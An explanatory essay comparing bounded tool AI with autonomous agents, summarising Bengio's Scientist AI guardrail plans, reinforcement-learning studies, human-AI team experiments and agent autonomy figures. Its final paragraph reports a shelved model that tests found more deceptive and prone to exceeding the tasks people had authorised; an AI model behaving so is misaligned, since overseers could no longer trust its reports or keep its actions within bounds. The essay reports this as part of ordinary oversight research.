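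In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio argued that the design might be more capable than current models, because a system that learns cause and effect should cope better with unfamiliar situations. He said it could reuse today's networks and most of the same data, and need not cost more to train. When Wiblin asked why AI companies weren't investing more in it, Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their existing systems.

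To test these claims, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which would show sooner whether honesty can improve without a collapse in capability, but would lose the mathematical guarantees. In July, LawZero was still proposing experiments to test the paper's assumptions, and its evidence that Scientist AI can compete is so far theoretical.

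Critics whom Wiblin mentions argue that LawZero's work may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, while a model on that scale would need billions. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, so researchers should try several approaches. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that the work will finish in time.

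Timing may matter less for the first planned product, a guardrail that estimates the risk that another AI's action would cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high. Companies could add it to agents they already sell, so it would not have to outperform those agents at their tasks. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

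Bengio has since acknowledged to Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and said that his group was extending the design to build one. The agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal safely, then choose what to do based on those estimates. Bengio believes that the agent can have the same kind of safety guarantees, but the published safety case does not cover it.

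## Experiments and deployed systems: what happened when AI was allowed to act

### Learning by trial

AlphaGo is Gwern's clearest case of a system that learned more by acting. Its developers first trained it to predict the next move in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. Gwern says that playing against itself then made it superhuman, because those games took it into positions that never came up in the human records. Its successor AlphaZero skipped the human games and became stronger still.

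Go suits reinforcement learning (RL) unusually well because games are very easy to simulate, the rules are exact and every game has a winner. AlphaGo's moves also had no effect outside the simulator, and people could use a program trained this way just to recommend moves. AlphaGo is good evidence for RL as a training method, but it provides little evidence about whether the finished system needs to act.

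The same is true of the best-known result with language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a pretrained model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on problems with checkable answers. They gave it no worked solutions and rewarded it only when the final answer was right and in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. This first version mixed English with Chinese and followed instructions poorly, so the team added further training, some of it on example conversations, to make the released model, R1.

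R1 couldn't use a search engine or a calculator, so it is a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Reinforcement learning made it a much better tool.

### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

A higher score can mean a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by giving each model many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

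Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A in 5% of its attempts and problem B in 3%. RL raises the success rate on A to 90% but reduces the rate on B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the RL model averages 45% and the original 4%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original will almost certainly solve both, while the RL model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it, given 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning for its correct answers to the hardest questions it could solve in one set, and found a sound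 argument in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 questions. They concluded that RL, as developers then practised it, drew out abilities the models already had from pretraining.

This finding hardly matters to a developer trying to win customers, who want the right answer the first time. Pass@k counts a success even when nobody can tell which of the 128 answers is correct. In programming, automatic tests can often identify it, but the developer still has to pay for every attempt. The finding is a bigger problem for Gwern's claim that acting makes systems more intelligent, because it suggests that what a system learns from predicting fixed data limits what it can do.

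Work published in 2026 explains much of the result and limits how far it applies. The usual reinforcement learning (RL) method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the student's ability, then applied RL, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by half a point with RL alone.

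Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows that a little help can be enough for reinforcement learning (RL) to teach a model to combine skills. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. RL didn't improve two of the models. It raised the third from zero to 48% on a single attempt because, according to the training records, that model had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL began. One of the other two models got 6% right after seeing 100 worked examples of the combined problems, and RL then raised this to 45%.

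A more informative reward may have the same effect. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* found, in a controlled setting, that RL can teach behaviour almost absent from the original model if the reward is accurate and detailed enough. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess. RL strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never tried, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

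RL can take a model beyond what it learned from prediction, but it needs some successful examples to build on. This fits Gwern's remark that RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. RL also helps bounded systems, because people can supply the examples and the training can run entirely inside the developer's computers. Scientist AI would not benefit, since its design excludes this kind of training.

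### Acting to find information

In most of these experiments the model only writes an answer. But in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and up to five rounds to use it. Some questions needed two linked searches. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who directed the film.

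The researchers trained one copy of the model with RL and another to imitate expert searches, using the same 200 questions. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 linked questions, the RL copy solved 81, the untrained model 77 and the imitator 73. This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that RL expanded the model's ability. The RL copy solved five questions that the untrained model missed, and the untrained model solved one that the RL copy missed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On a single attempt, the untrained model was slightly ahead. The RL copy's advantage over the imitator is more convincing, because it solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved.

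Access to the search tool mattered much more than the training method. On questions that compared two things, every model scored near zero without search and above 80% with it, given enough attempts. The models needed facts they didn't have, and better reasoning could not replace them. But a search is a very limited action and close to the simple, safe ways of fetching data that Karnofsky was willing to allow his tool.

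### When a person works with the AI

Removing people saves time but might reduce accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

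The effect of working together depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone, which matters more for this dispute than the average. When people were better than the AI, the pair tended to outperform both. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. If this pattern holds, a human partner will lower accuracy on more tasks as AI improves.

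The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, but a later study of chatbots found a much larger loss from human involvement. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without them.

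The participants were members of the public acting out written scenarios, not experts checking a machine's work. The models working alone had an advantage because they started with a complete description, while the participants had to decide which details to mention. Real patients have to do that too, so removing the person can't raise the score to 94.9%. An AI that asks better questions might help, and a tool AI can do that.

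Both studies also measure accuracy over ordinary cases. A supervisor meant to prevent a rare disaster could slightly lower average accuracy and still be worth having, but neither study tests this.

In Gwern's history of computer-assisted chess, grandmasters in the late 1990s chose most of their own moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were often not grandmasters relied mostly on the program, but still won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, even one as small as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

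Chess shows how a useful human role can shrink to almost nothing in about ten years as the software improves. But this was not an experiment, and in chess nobody needs to clarify what counts as winning. The program that plays better without a person chooses every move, but it is still a bounded system because it can only play chess.

### Where the computation goes

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern in 2023 that most of an agent's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data, without acting. He accepted that people would build agents and find them useful. But he estimated that developers spent 99.9% of a chatbot's training computation on this pretraining, and he considered the rest a small addition. A model can't take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. On this view, anyone building a tool can use the same pretrained predictor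 as someone building an agent.

The 99.9% figure is out of date for models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the extra computation OpenAI used to train o1, its first such model, was probably under 10% of the amount used for pretraining. That extra computation was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining computation grew four- or fivefold a year. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. By May 2026, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* had reported that Cursor, which makes programming software, used more computation on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the underlying model. Composer is a specialised coding model, so the ratio may be lower for general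 ones. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of energy use, expects RL's share to keep rising, partly because agents have to generate long sequences of actions during training.

The share of computation is also a poor measure of what each stage contributes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed comparing models by how well they predict text after pretraining. His proposal is the closest recent view to Barak's. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure leaves out everything a model gains from RL. A Japanese summary of the reply, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models, where a lower loss means better prediction and the index combines measures of what the finished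 model can do.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than the other three models and scores 10 points above GPT-4o. The o3 model predicts text about as well as GPT-4o but scores 22 points above it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the GPT-4o base model, so o3's gain must come from what happened after pretraining. Part of it comes from spending longer on each answer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model.

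RL is also an inefficient way to learn. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord points out that a model may write thousands of words and be told only whether the result is right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets feedback on every word. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on how RL scales and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o3.

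Barak was right that RL depends on a good predictor. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, longer pretraining led to better results after RL and faster improvement during it. But as the training budget grew, the ideal share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for their model with 20 million parameters. A developer would now give up a large part of what makes the leading models capable if it refused to use RL, but not if it used RL and then sold only advice.

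### What companies and users chose

Gwern's commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a recommender that predicted the next video a user would watch with one that used RL to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it "The largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The result is real, but it measures success by the company's standard, which may not be the viewers'. The new system still only recommended videos, and people still chose what to watch. YouTube improved the training goal without having to give the software any new powers.

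Developers have since given AI systems much more freedom. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a task takes a skilled human and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was about one hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. A person who checked only finished work could therefore do so once for every three or four days of human labour, although half the attempts at tasks that long would fail.

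The leading labs also use agents to build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this work AI does, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

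Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. A rival that kept people involved would therefore not yet have been at much of a disadvantage against DeepMind. The jump in Anthropic's figure within six months suggests that this could change quickly.

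Users have also begun to stop approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, much as Drexler proposed for AI research.

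These figures show strong demand for agents, but none of them compares agents with bounded systems of equal cost, so they don't show that the bounded systems would have lost. A fair test would spend the same amount on two versions of one pretrained model, one free to act and one with limits, then compare their results after subtracting the cost of supervision and mistakes. Popularity is especially weak evidence against task-directed AGI, because many of the agents people now use are already bounded. A coding agent that receives an order, works on it for some hours and stops is much closer to Bostrom's genie than to his sovereign.

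Companies can also resist the pressure for a time. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI accepted a delay while its rivals continued to release models, but the delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to hold the earlier model back, since customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions.
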